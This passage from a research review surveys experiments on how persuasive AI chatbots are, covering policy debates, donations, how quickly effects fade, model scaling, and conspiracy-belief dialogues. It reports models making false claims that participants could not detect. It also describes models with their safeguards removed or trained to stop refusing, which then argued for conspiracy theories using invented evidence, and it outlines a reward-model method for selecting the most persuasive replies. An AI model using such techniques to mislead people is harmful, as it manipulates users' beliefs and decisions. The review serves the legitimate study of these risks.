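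The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The researchers used an automated system to identify these claims and verify them through web searches. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants' ratings of their partners are consistent with this. Slowing the AI down reduced the perceived strength of its arguments and how much people felt they had learned by about 12 points each, but reduced their sense of being understood by only about half as much.

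This evidence is good but not conclusive. Groups that made more claims also differed in other ways, and 13 averages can fit a line by chance. Even if making more claims does persuade people, the reason is unclear. Each claim may add a little weight, as each item did for the listener who thought that 30 favourable facts were all the evidence. A persuader who makes more claims may also be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular person. Or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, and the difference matters because only the second would let a better persuader succeed with a few well-chosen facts.

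Persuasion also rises more slowly as the number of claims grows, with each doubling adding about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points, or 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, an AI would need about a thousand claims to move people by 26 points, which is more than anyone would read.

Two alternative explanations found little support. Liu and colleagues had suggested that Claude was more persuasive because it sounded more certain, using words such as "completely" and "definitely" more often than the humans did. But the newer models used fewer such words than the humans and were still more persuasive. The second explanation is that humans can make up for fewer facts with warmth. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive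 than the rest, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Giving money away

People can agree with a policy without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment asked them for money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The 2,888 participants each talked with Claude Opus 4.6, talked with one of the firm's canvassers, or had a conversation about something unrelated. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

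The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with the control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Most of this gap came from larger gifts. Only six more people in every 100 gave after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, but the AI's donors gave about 13 pence more each. The AI had instructions to stick to concrete facts about what a donation achieves, but participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, including ones it had no instructions to use. People who felt persuaded may simply have rated everything highly.

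This is the best evidence so far that AI's advantage extends to what people do, though the decision was easy. The money was a bonus participants had just received, the cause was popular, and even someone who gave it all gave up only £1. The canvassers normally work face to face, so typing put them at a disadvantage. A threefold advantage over professionals in these conditions is impressive, but the study didn't test whether the AI could get people to act against their own interests.

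### Claims that nobody could check

The most worrying result is that participants apparently didn't notice differences in accuracy, even though some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less. For each conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of the persuader's claims that were false with the participant's sense that the partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was only 0.05. False claims were linked as strongly as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot, and about as strongly to persuasion.

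The real correlation may be a little higher, because an automated fact-checker's mistakes would weaken any measured relationship. Still, this is a large gap in people's defences. The Polish students could check the claim that exercise detoxifies the brain against what they knew. The quiz takers who grew wary of Claude had often already been confident of the right answer. A listener who hears a plausible figure about British public spending has nothing to compare it with.

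Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's rational listener, these participants seem not to have discounted what they heard to allow for lies. If that holds in general, a dishonest persuader can always make up claims for whichever side it argues, and its steering range should be wider than an honest one's. The falsehoods need not be deliberate. Lin and colleagues instructed their chatbots to be truthful, but in all three countries the ones arguing for right-leaning candidates still made more inaccurate claims than the others. Rand told AFP that this was probably because the models reproduce patterns in their training data.

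Telling people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written policy messages moved readers by 9.7 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw an "AI" label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how far they moved. Warning people that the AI is biased works better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people discussed economic misconceptions with ChatGPT, and a warning that it was biased against their party cut its effect by 28%. Most of the effect remained, and an AI trying to steer someone would not give the warning.

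### What was left after several months

In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people from Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments rated the same policies again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI was still ahead by 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

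The researchers hadn't planned this survey when they registered their experiments, and some participants did not come back. Other studies suggest a similar rate of decay, so most of the effect of a single conversation seems to disappear within a few months. In Lin and colleagues' work, about a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, and in Chen and colleagues' first tuition-fee experiment, about 5 of 13 points remained after five weeks.

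The AI probably did change some minds, because a small effect remained ten months later, when participants who had merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep it up. For a vote or an opinion that has to last, losing 85% of the effect severely limits the AI's influence, unless it can keep talking to the person. But this fading offers no protection when people decide at the end of the conversation, as they did with the donations and would with a fraudulent payment.

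The immediate figures also come from an unusual audience. Participants had signed up for paid surveys at about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded those who failed an engagement check. The AI's lead held in people's first sessions and in 45 of 49 subgroups, so it doesn't depend on one kind of participant. But everyone in the sample was willing to read and answer a stranger's arguments for a quarter of an hour. When Chen and colleagues advertised a political chatbot to ordinary users of Meta's platforms, hardly anyone talked to it.

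Outsiders can rerun the statistics, but they can't read most of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute does not allow the transcripts to be shared because they contain personal data and people could use them to train more persuasive models. The researchers published 24 examples. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on the team's automated system for the counts of claims and falsehoods.

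### Half the opponents

The AI had a great deal of influence on participants who initially opposed the position they were to hear argued. After talking to it for 14 minutes, 48% supported the position, the figure closest to near-certain persuasion. Among those who talked to the various groups of humans, between 24% and 34% did.

Some of these opponents started near the middle of the scale. Someone who rated a policy at 40 out of 100 was presumably an opponent, and the average shift of about 14 points would have made her a supporter. Others would have drifted across the middle after any conversation. The experiments didn't have the AI argue against the same position, so they only allow a rough estimate of the steering range. If the AI had argued the other way, hardly any of these opponents would have ended up in support, so the range for this group would be below 48 points, perhaps around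 40. That is wider than Claude's range in the quiz on questions where people had started out on the other side.

The experiment was also about as favourable to the AI as such a test could be. The opinions were about national policy, so participants lost nothing by changing them, and the AI had their full attention, its best-known strategy and no opponent. Slightly more than half of the people who initially disagreed with the AI still disagreed at the end. An AI that almost always persuaded people would have won over nearly all of them, and would have won nearly all of them back if the researchers had then told it to argue the other side.

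## What makes a model more persuasive, and whether the gains level off

The AI in the debater experiments left some opponents unconvinced. Whether a later model could win them over depends on what makes a model persuasive and how much more persuasive developers can make one. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. Several of these researchers later ran the debater experiments.

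The three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, and 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, participants rated a position from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated the position again. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the person to measure the effect of each separately.

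| Change | Average gain (points) | Effect without the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Training an open model to imitate successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) | 7.3 |
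| Instructions to give facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 | 6.1 to 6.9 |

Personal information added at most one point to the effect, whether the researchers used it in the model's instructions, in its training or in choosing its replies. A conversation with the model had about 50% more effect than a single message.

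### Size matters less than it seemed it might

In a test of single messages, larger language models were more persuasive, but each further gain needed a much larger model. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024; later version in PNAS, 2025) reports an experiment with 25,982 people, using 720 short messages that 24 models wrote on ten American policy issues. A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points, and each tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points. Some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the best commercial ones, which probably had hundreds of billions.

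The researchers then looked for what the larger models did better. Message length, readability, and moral or emotional language didn't predict persuasion. The only predictor was whether the message made sense, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Once they adjusted for this, size no longer made a significant difference. The largest models already had perfect scores on this measure, so the researchers expected an "imminent ceiling", which they put at about 12 points for a single message. They warned that the ceiling could be higher for models trained to persuade.

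For single messages, it still looks reasonable to think that the gains from model size level off. A year later, a message from GPT-4.5, a much larger model, moved British readers by 6.9 points, though on different issues. In conversation, however, larger models were still more persuasive. When the researchers gave open models identical further training, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. A curve that could flatten out predicted the results no better than a constant gain per tenfold increase, so there was no sign of a ceiling within the sizes tested.

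Among commercial models, larger ones were not consistently more persuasive. GPT-4o from March 2025 moved people by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3, although outside estimates suggest those two used five to twelve times as much computing power. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points. The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o must come largely from post-training, the further training a model gets after its initial training. That difference was larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI has not published what it changed. The 2024 study was roughly right about the effect of size but a poor guide to how persuasive AI would become, because size was not the main thing that changed.

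### Training a model to pick persuasive replies

Companies post-train models to be helpful and to follow instructions. Researchers can also do it to make them persuasive, and the method that worked best in the Science study had four steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which an AI had tried to persuade someone, with a record of how far that person's opinion moved.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far the person would move. This copy is the reward model.
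3. In each new conversation, the persuading model drafted 12 possible replies to the participant's latest message (20 in the last experiment).
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. The system repeated steps 3 and 4 on every turn.

This method improves persuasion by discarding the model's weaker drafts, without changing the model that writes them. It still made Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This matters for misuse, because someone who controls a small open model doesn't need to get past a company's safeguards.

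The commercial models gained much less. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were more alike, so using the reward model to choose among them would make little difference.

The other method, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, produced no detectable gain. This may be because some of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, which a model can't copy.

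Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found nearly the reverse. They trained the same small Llama model first on conspiracy websites, to stop it refusing requests, then on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments, so that it would prefer the stronger. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten divisive issues. Training on persuasive arguments made the model's texts 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive, and training on pairs added nothing.

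The two results may be compatible. A model just trained on conspiracy websites is presumably a bad persuader, so it had more to gain from imitating good arguments. The test of the final stage was also weak. Dalmiere and colleagues chose among versions of the model by checking whether the output was coherent, not whether it persuaded anyone. They also found GPT-4 no more persuasive than a neutral text, which suggests that their experiment was bad at detecting modest effects. The Science study is much larger and measured people's reactions to conversations, so it deserves more weight. But neither study shows what a company could achieve with serious effort.

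### More claims, and more false ones

Telling the model to provide a lot of facts and evidence worked best. Two of the instructions drawn from research on human persuasion, to appeal to the listener's moral values and to draw out the listener's views before arguing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across all the instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

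To count and check the claims, the researchers used one AI model to extract 466,769 of them from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate their accuracy. The ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

- The newer GPT-4o, 3.5 points more persuasive than the older version, had a share of accurate claims about 13 points lower.
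- Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.
- Using a reward model to choose replies lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points.
- Training the open models to imitate successful conversations made them about five points more accurate and no more persuasive.

This doesn't mean that the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive either. More likely, a model pushed to produce 25 facts about rail fares runs out of reliable ones and starts guessing.

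If so, the trade-off is specific to particular models, and a model with better access to facts could be both persuasive and accurate. Requiring honesty would then do little to limit how persuasive a model can be. In the later debater experiments, some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

The number of claims also cannot be the whole explanation. The reward model made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would be worth about a third of a point. In the debater experiments, debaters made about 54% more claims after coaching, an increase that Hackenburg and colleagues put at 1.6, so they must have reached roughly 4.6 per conversation. The AI restricted to human speed made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have been more persuasive on average,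 and a model that learned to do the same without slowing down would be more persuasive than any the researchers have tested.

Finally, the Science team estimated what a persuader could achieve by combining everything that worked. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations in their data with the highest predicted persuasiveness, then checked how far those participants had moved. The average was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conversations. Among people who initially disagreed, it was 26.1, compared with 15.2. The 500 conversations averaged 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, so a typical participant read about seven inaccurate claims, compared with one in an average conversation.

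### Newer generations of models

Models have changed a great deal since May 2025, but there is little evidence on whether each generation persuades better. The most useful evidence comes from the two experiments in which Chen and colleagues found that newer models beat campaign advertisements. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models they tested changed between August and November 2025, but Grok 4 stayed the same, so it can serve as a baseline. Averaged over the two policies, Claude's lead over Grok grew from about 3 points to nearly 7, GPT's from nothing to about 4, and Gemini's from about 2 to 3.

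All three lines gained, but the uncertainty in each figure is about as large as the change. Unlike in August, all the November participants heard arguments against their view, and Grok may have done worse than the others in that situation.

These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that using more facts is always best. The instruction to use facts made Claude and Grok more persuasive but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-5 without that instruction was the most persuasive combination in the November experiment. It often urged people to do something, such as call their state representative, and shifts were larger in conversations with more of these appeals. Chen and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and people who are already being persuaded may prompt more such appeals.

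Other work links persuasion to general ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI on nine controversial topics, in which more capable models persuaded people more often and weaker ones sometimes hardened the view they were trying to change. But the link depends on what people mean by persuasion. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests on fifteen models released between 2023 and 2026. Seven different models came first on at least one test, and one of the newest, Claude Fable 5.1, came first on two and last on another.

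In the nine tests, the more capable models did better on most measures of honest argument but not on most measures of manipulation, partly because they often refused to manipulate. A low manipulation score can therefore reflect refusal rather than inability. Most of the tests also used another AI as the listener, so they are weak evidence of how well the models persuade people.

### Worked example: how many claims would a range of 100 take?

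In the debater experiments, the AI made 37 claims in a conversation and moved people by 13.9 points, and each doubling of the number of claims added about 2.6 points. Suppose that this pattern continued indefinitely and that the AI were equally good at arguing either side. Its steering range on the rating scale would then be twice its effect, or about 28 points, and would grow by 5.2 points with each doubling. Reaching 100 points would take 14 doublings.

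| Shift in each direction (points) | Steering range (points) | Claims in one conversation | Words | Reading time at 240 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (measured) | 28 | 37 | 1,750 | 7 minutes |
| 20 | 40 | About 190 | About 9,000 | 37 minutes |
| 40 | 80 | About 39,000 | About 1.8 million | About 130 hours |
| 50 | 100 | About 560,000 | About 26 million | About 1,800 hours |

The last row amounts to nearly a year of full-time reading about a single policy, and no policy has half a million relevant facts. A person's choice can change before her rating reaches the end of the scale, so the table overstates what it takes to sway someone who starts near the middle. But someone who starts at 10 has to move 40 points to cross the midpoint, which would take three weeks of full-time reading at this rate.

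Whether persuasion could make choices foregone conclusions depends almost entirely on whether each added claim keeps having the same effect. If the Science study's figure of 0.3 points per claim held at any number of claims, an AI could reach 50 points with about 160 claims, or half an hour of reading. The debater experiments are evidence against a constant rate. At 0.3 points per claim, going from 12 claims to 37 should have added 7.5 points, but the difference was only 4.2. The restricted AI was also slower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of claims, but if anything the delay should have made the gap larger. Nobody has tested conversations with several hundred claims, and people might well stop paying attention long before the end of one.

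The other measured factors also fall short of a 50-point average effect. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so raising the average effect from 10.6 points to 50 through size alone would take about 25 such increases. Choosing from 1,000 drafts instead of 12 would roughly double the gain from a reward model, to between four and five points, if draft quality follows a bell curve and the reward model judges the larger set equally well.

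### Where a ceiling might come from

The reading problem limits persuasion by volume, but an AI might find a better method. The Science team points to theories, including Mercier's, that human psychology sets a hard limit on persuasion whatever the method. Opinions are tied to other commitments, such as a party, a religion or an earlier public statement, and someone who changes an opinion may have to give those up too.

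In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after each message from GPT-5, then used a statistical method to sort 84 conversations into two groups. In 44 of them, people moved by only about 4% of the scale. In the other 40, they moved by about 44%, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back. The method would have produced two groups from almost any data, so it doesn't prove that there are two kinds of people. Still, many people barely responded to a strong model, and the early movement suggests that longer conversations of the same sort wouldn't add much.

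Attention is the third constraint. Few people outside paid surveys will start such a conversation, as the advertisements on Meta's platforms showed, and a more persuasive model would not change that.

The main reason to doubt that persuasiveness will level off near today's level is that developers have hardly tried to increase it. The reward model chose only among drafts written under the same instructions, so the researchers say their result is probably a lower bound. A company could instead use the reward model's scores to retrain the model that writes the drafts. The drafts would then improve with each round, and the calculation for 1,000 drafts would no longer apply. It is unknown whether this would add a few points or many, and no publicly available experiment has come close to testing it.

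The evidence also comes almost entirely from typed text, and a friendly or worried voice might affect people in ways that text doesn't. When Moore and colleagues had 24 people talk to GPT-5 aloud, it was clearly more persuasive than an unrelated conversation, but the sample was too small to show whether speech is more persuasive than text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent large studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages. But those videos couldn't respond to the viewer, and the researchers say live voice and video conversations still need testing.

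## What the conspiracy-belief dialogues show

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that one short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, cut people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about 20%. Many psychologists had thought that arguing with believers was nearly pointless, and conspiracy theories look much harder to shift than opinions about national policy or answers to trivia questions.

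### Talking people out of their own theories

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had convinced them. The model summarized this account in one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. The researchers kept only the 2,190 Americans who had named an actual conspiracy theory and rated it at least 50. The model then received each participant's theory, reasons and rating, with instructions to argue them out of the belief. They exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

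In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory with the AI and by 1% in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27% of participants who had talked with the AI rated their theory below 50, meaning they now thought it more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group. The AI also reduced belief in theories tied to current politics, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview.

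The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and detected no rebound in their conspiracy beliefs. About a third had dropped out by the second follow-up, but their initial beliefs were similar to those of the participants who stayed. Changes in policy opinions fade much faster, as the follow-up to the debater experiments showed. This may be because voters hear new claims about immigration every week, whereas someone who has learned why photographs from the Moon show no stars may never hear about it again.

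The conversations also had smaller effects on things the AI hadn't discussed. Average belief in a set of well-known theories fell by 3 points, while it rose by 1.6 points in the control group. People said they would be more likely to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory, but their willingness to join a protest in support of it, which was already low, did not detectably change. The researchers also tried to measure an action by offering people a petition against their theory, written by GPT-4 Turbo. One person who thought the government was hiding aliens was instead offered a petition for more openness about aliens. The measure failed because only about half of the petitions that raters checked opposed the theory.

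A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims, taken from example conversations on 11 kinds of theory, and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants named a theory that is true, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments on mind control. The AI does not seem to have talked them out of it, though there were too few of them to be sure.

### Why psychologists expected facts to fail

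According to a popular account, people adopt conspiracy theories because the theories meet psychological needs, such as for control, certainty or a feeling of being special. Disproving a theory doesn't remove the need, so if this account is right, believers will find some way to reject the evidence. They can easily do so by treating any evidence against the plot as part of the cover-up.

Costello and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that earlier attempts failed because the counterevidence was too general. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons. A model can respond to the reasons a person has just typed, whereas a leaflet can't cover them all. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters much more than the team had thought, "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs".

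Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, praised the study but disputed this conclusion in the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. He compared a conspiracy theory to junk food: "You eat it, but you're still hungry." He thinks the needs remain after the conversation, and he correctly pointed out that most participants still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, nearly three-quarters of those treated stayed at or above the midpoint of the belief scale. But if the needs were as strong as he suggests, people who lost confidence in one theory should have turned to others. Instead, their belief in other theories fell slightly.

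### Which part of the conversation mattered

The original conversations combined many possible causes, including facts, politeness, attention and machines' reputation for neutrality. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) varied these one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 conspiracy believers.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
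| GPT-4 | Nothing | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 | Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| GPT-4 | Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 | Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 | Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Nothing | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
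| GPT-5.2 | Had the AI discuss an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that made a clear difference. Without them, belief hardly fell, even though the AI still told people that their theory was false and used more stories and appeals to empathy.

The experiments could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect, so smaller contributions from the other ingredients remain possible. The brief version made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. At the rate measured in the debater experiments, this cut should have reduced the effect by only about 1.5 points, so the result doesn't show that the number of claims is unimportant.

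Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether talking to an AI reduces belief in conspiracy theories about recent events, when few facts are known. They recruited believers within days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The AI reduced belief by about 7 points more than an unrelated conversation, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts. After the attack on Trump, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman, the AI relied less on facts and more on questions and on advice to wait for evidence. So a model can weaken belief in a theory by pointing out how little evidence supports it, but the effect was roughly half as large as for older theories.

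The later effects were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth would stay hidden. In the Kirk study, the AI had no detectable effect on belief in conspiracy theories about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later.

### Whether it helps to be a machine

People might also be persuaded because they think a machine has no agenda. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no detectable difference. Of those told they were talking to an expert, 45% later described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human,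 while 21% suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande et al., 2026) did find a difference for theories about Covid-19. Belief fell by 7.9 points more than in a control group when people thought their partner was an AI, and by 13.8 points more when they thought it was a person. This comparison may overstate the advantage of the human label, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they had talked to a human and who may have been harder to persuade. Even if the gap is real, it implies that people are less persuaded when they think they are talking to a machine, so the AI's effect must come mostly from its arguments.

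Ballot and colleagues are also a rare check from outside the original group, since Costello, Pennycook or Rand worked on nearly all the other studies. They suspect that the 2024 result was larger partly because many participants had little personal stake in their theory. The most common topic, at 15%, was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Covid theories matter more to people's lives, and the AI reduced belief in them less.

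### The same method in reverse

Conversations in which an AI only argues against a theory can't show how much control it has. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both directions in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. Automated checks classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, and in three of the experiments the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence.

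The gap between the two groups measures the steering range on the rating scale. This comparison needs no control group, because any change that would have happened anyway affects both groups equally. The last column of the table estimates how much the AI changed the share of people who thought their theory more likely true than false. The estimate assumes that everyone started at the first experiment's average of 55 and that final ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, about the spread in the *Just the Facts* conversations.

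| AI persuader | Rise when it argued for the theory | Fall when it argued against | Steering range on the scale | Estimated range in the share who believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 25.7 | About 38 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 24.8 | About 37 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 15.5 | About 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.3 | About 56 |
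| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 41.4 | About 59 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 39.4 | About 56 |

Assuming a spread of 20 or 30 points instead would shift the estimates by roughly 5 to 10 points. Even so, the last three are probably the widest ranges yet seen in an experiment with a capable AI, well above the 34 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the trivia quiz. The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o, so the table doesn't show whether they argued better or just wrote more.

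OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, usually did not follow the researchers' instructions to argue for a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%, and belief fell by 14 points. Someone who wanted to spread a conspiracy theory would presumably choose another model.

### Corrections, and a rule against lying

In the first experiment, an AI made the case for a conspiracy theory to some participants. Afterward, the researchers told these participants that the AI might have made things up. A second AI, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

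Few victims of a real deception would get such a good correction, within minutes and from a system that had an exact record of what they had heard. The result also shows how easily the same people moved in both directions. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This rose to 99% after a conversation in which standard GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected it. If nearly everybody moved this much, their conclusions would look foregone, but the researchers chose this case as an illustration. In the first experiment, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards a theory, and 16% moved that far away from one.

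In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds and left the AI's ability to debunk theories about the same. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it argued for the theory, it still had 64% of standard GPT-4o's effect. It achieved this by choosing true facts that misleadingly supported the theory, much as the AI did in the earlier example of 30 favourable items out of 100.

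### Evidence, apparent evidence or loose beliefs

These studies may show that people respond to evidence. Removing the facts eliminated most of the effect, and in the 2024 data the AI persuaded people more if they described themselves as open to changing their minds. Debunking also produced more very large changes in belief, so the truth may have had some advantage among people who revised their beliefs completely.

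However, when GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, it persuaded people of mostly false claims about as well as it dissuaded them when it argued against the theories. Participants also rated the AI that misled them as more informative and its arguments as stronger. People seem to have weighed the claims sensibly but been unable to check them during the conversation, a weakness that also appeared in the political conversations.

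Lying seems to help an AI persuade people more about conspiracy theories than about policy, where a model allowed to make things up was no more persuasive. A policy usually has enough real facts on each side, but an AI defending a false theory soon runs out of them, so a rule against lying weakens its case more.

The third possibility, that participants held their beliefs loosely, is partly true by design, because the experiments in which the AI argued both sides recruited only people who were unsure. Committed believers were harder to steer. In the *Just the Facts* conversations with GPT-5.2, 23% of those who started above the midpoint ended below it. An AI arguing for their theories could at best have kept everyone above the midpoint, so its steering range over whether they believed was at most about 23 points, compared with an estimated 56 to 59 for newer models talking to undecided people.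 The mathematical limit on persuading a rational listener also predicts that committed believers are harder to steer.

Loosely held beliefs can't be the whole explanation, though. Participants in the *Just the Facts* experiments initially rated their belief at about 80 out of 100, and belief still fell by 8 points among those who called their theory very or extremely important. Social support doesn't seem to protect a belief completely either. Among people who reported that nearly everyone close to them agreed with their theory, belief fell by about 7 points more than in the control group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports reductions even for theories that have supported prejudice for centuries.

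The results favour a combination of the three readings. People reason from what they hear, they can't check it, and how far they move depends on how firmly they held their initial view. In the two-sided experiments, the most movable quarter of participants had an estimated range of 39 points on the rating scale, compared with 17.5 for the least movable quarter. Participants who trusted AI more were easier to move in both directions, while frequent AI users were harder to move.

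### From past events to decisions

Changing one's mind about who killed Kennedy has no practical consequences, and Mercier thinks people guard beliefs of this kind least. None of these studies measured a consequential action. Ballot and colleagues, for example, measured belief in Covid theories but not whether people got vaccinated. In the Kirk study, the conversations did not change support for political violence, which was already low.

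The fourth two-sided experiment comes closest to testing action. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it in public. After the AI argued against a theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude Opus 4.6 argued for one, the share rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though Claude had raised private belief by 23 points. The steering range for a public statement was therefore about 33 points, nearly three-quarters of it from debunking.

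People may be warier of repeating a doubtful claim under their own name than of believing it, perhaps because their reputation is at stake. If so, they should be at least as cautious about a decision that could lose them money or a job. But the evidence for this comes from imaginary posts, and the caution only made it harder for an AI to talk people into saying something, not out of it.

An AI could also find it easier to steer decisions than beliefs about past events. Nearly all the good evidence shows that the Moon landing was real, so an AI limited to accurate claims had trouble arguing that it was faked. The manager deciding whether to close a warehouse has to judge the future, and there may be true reasons on both sides, such as falling demand and the cost of replacing experienced staff. An AI could make a good case for either choice without lying to her, so a rule against lying would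 probably protect her less than it protected the people who were unsure about a hoax.

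## What personal knowledge and repeated contact add

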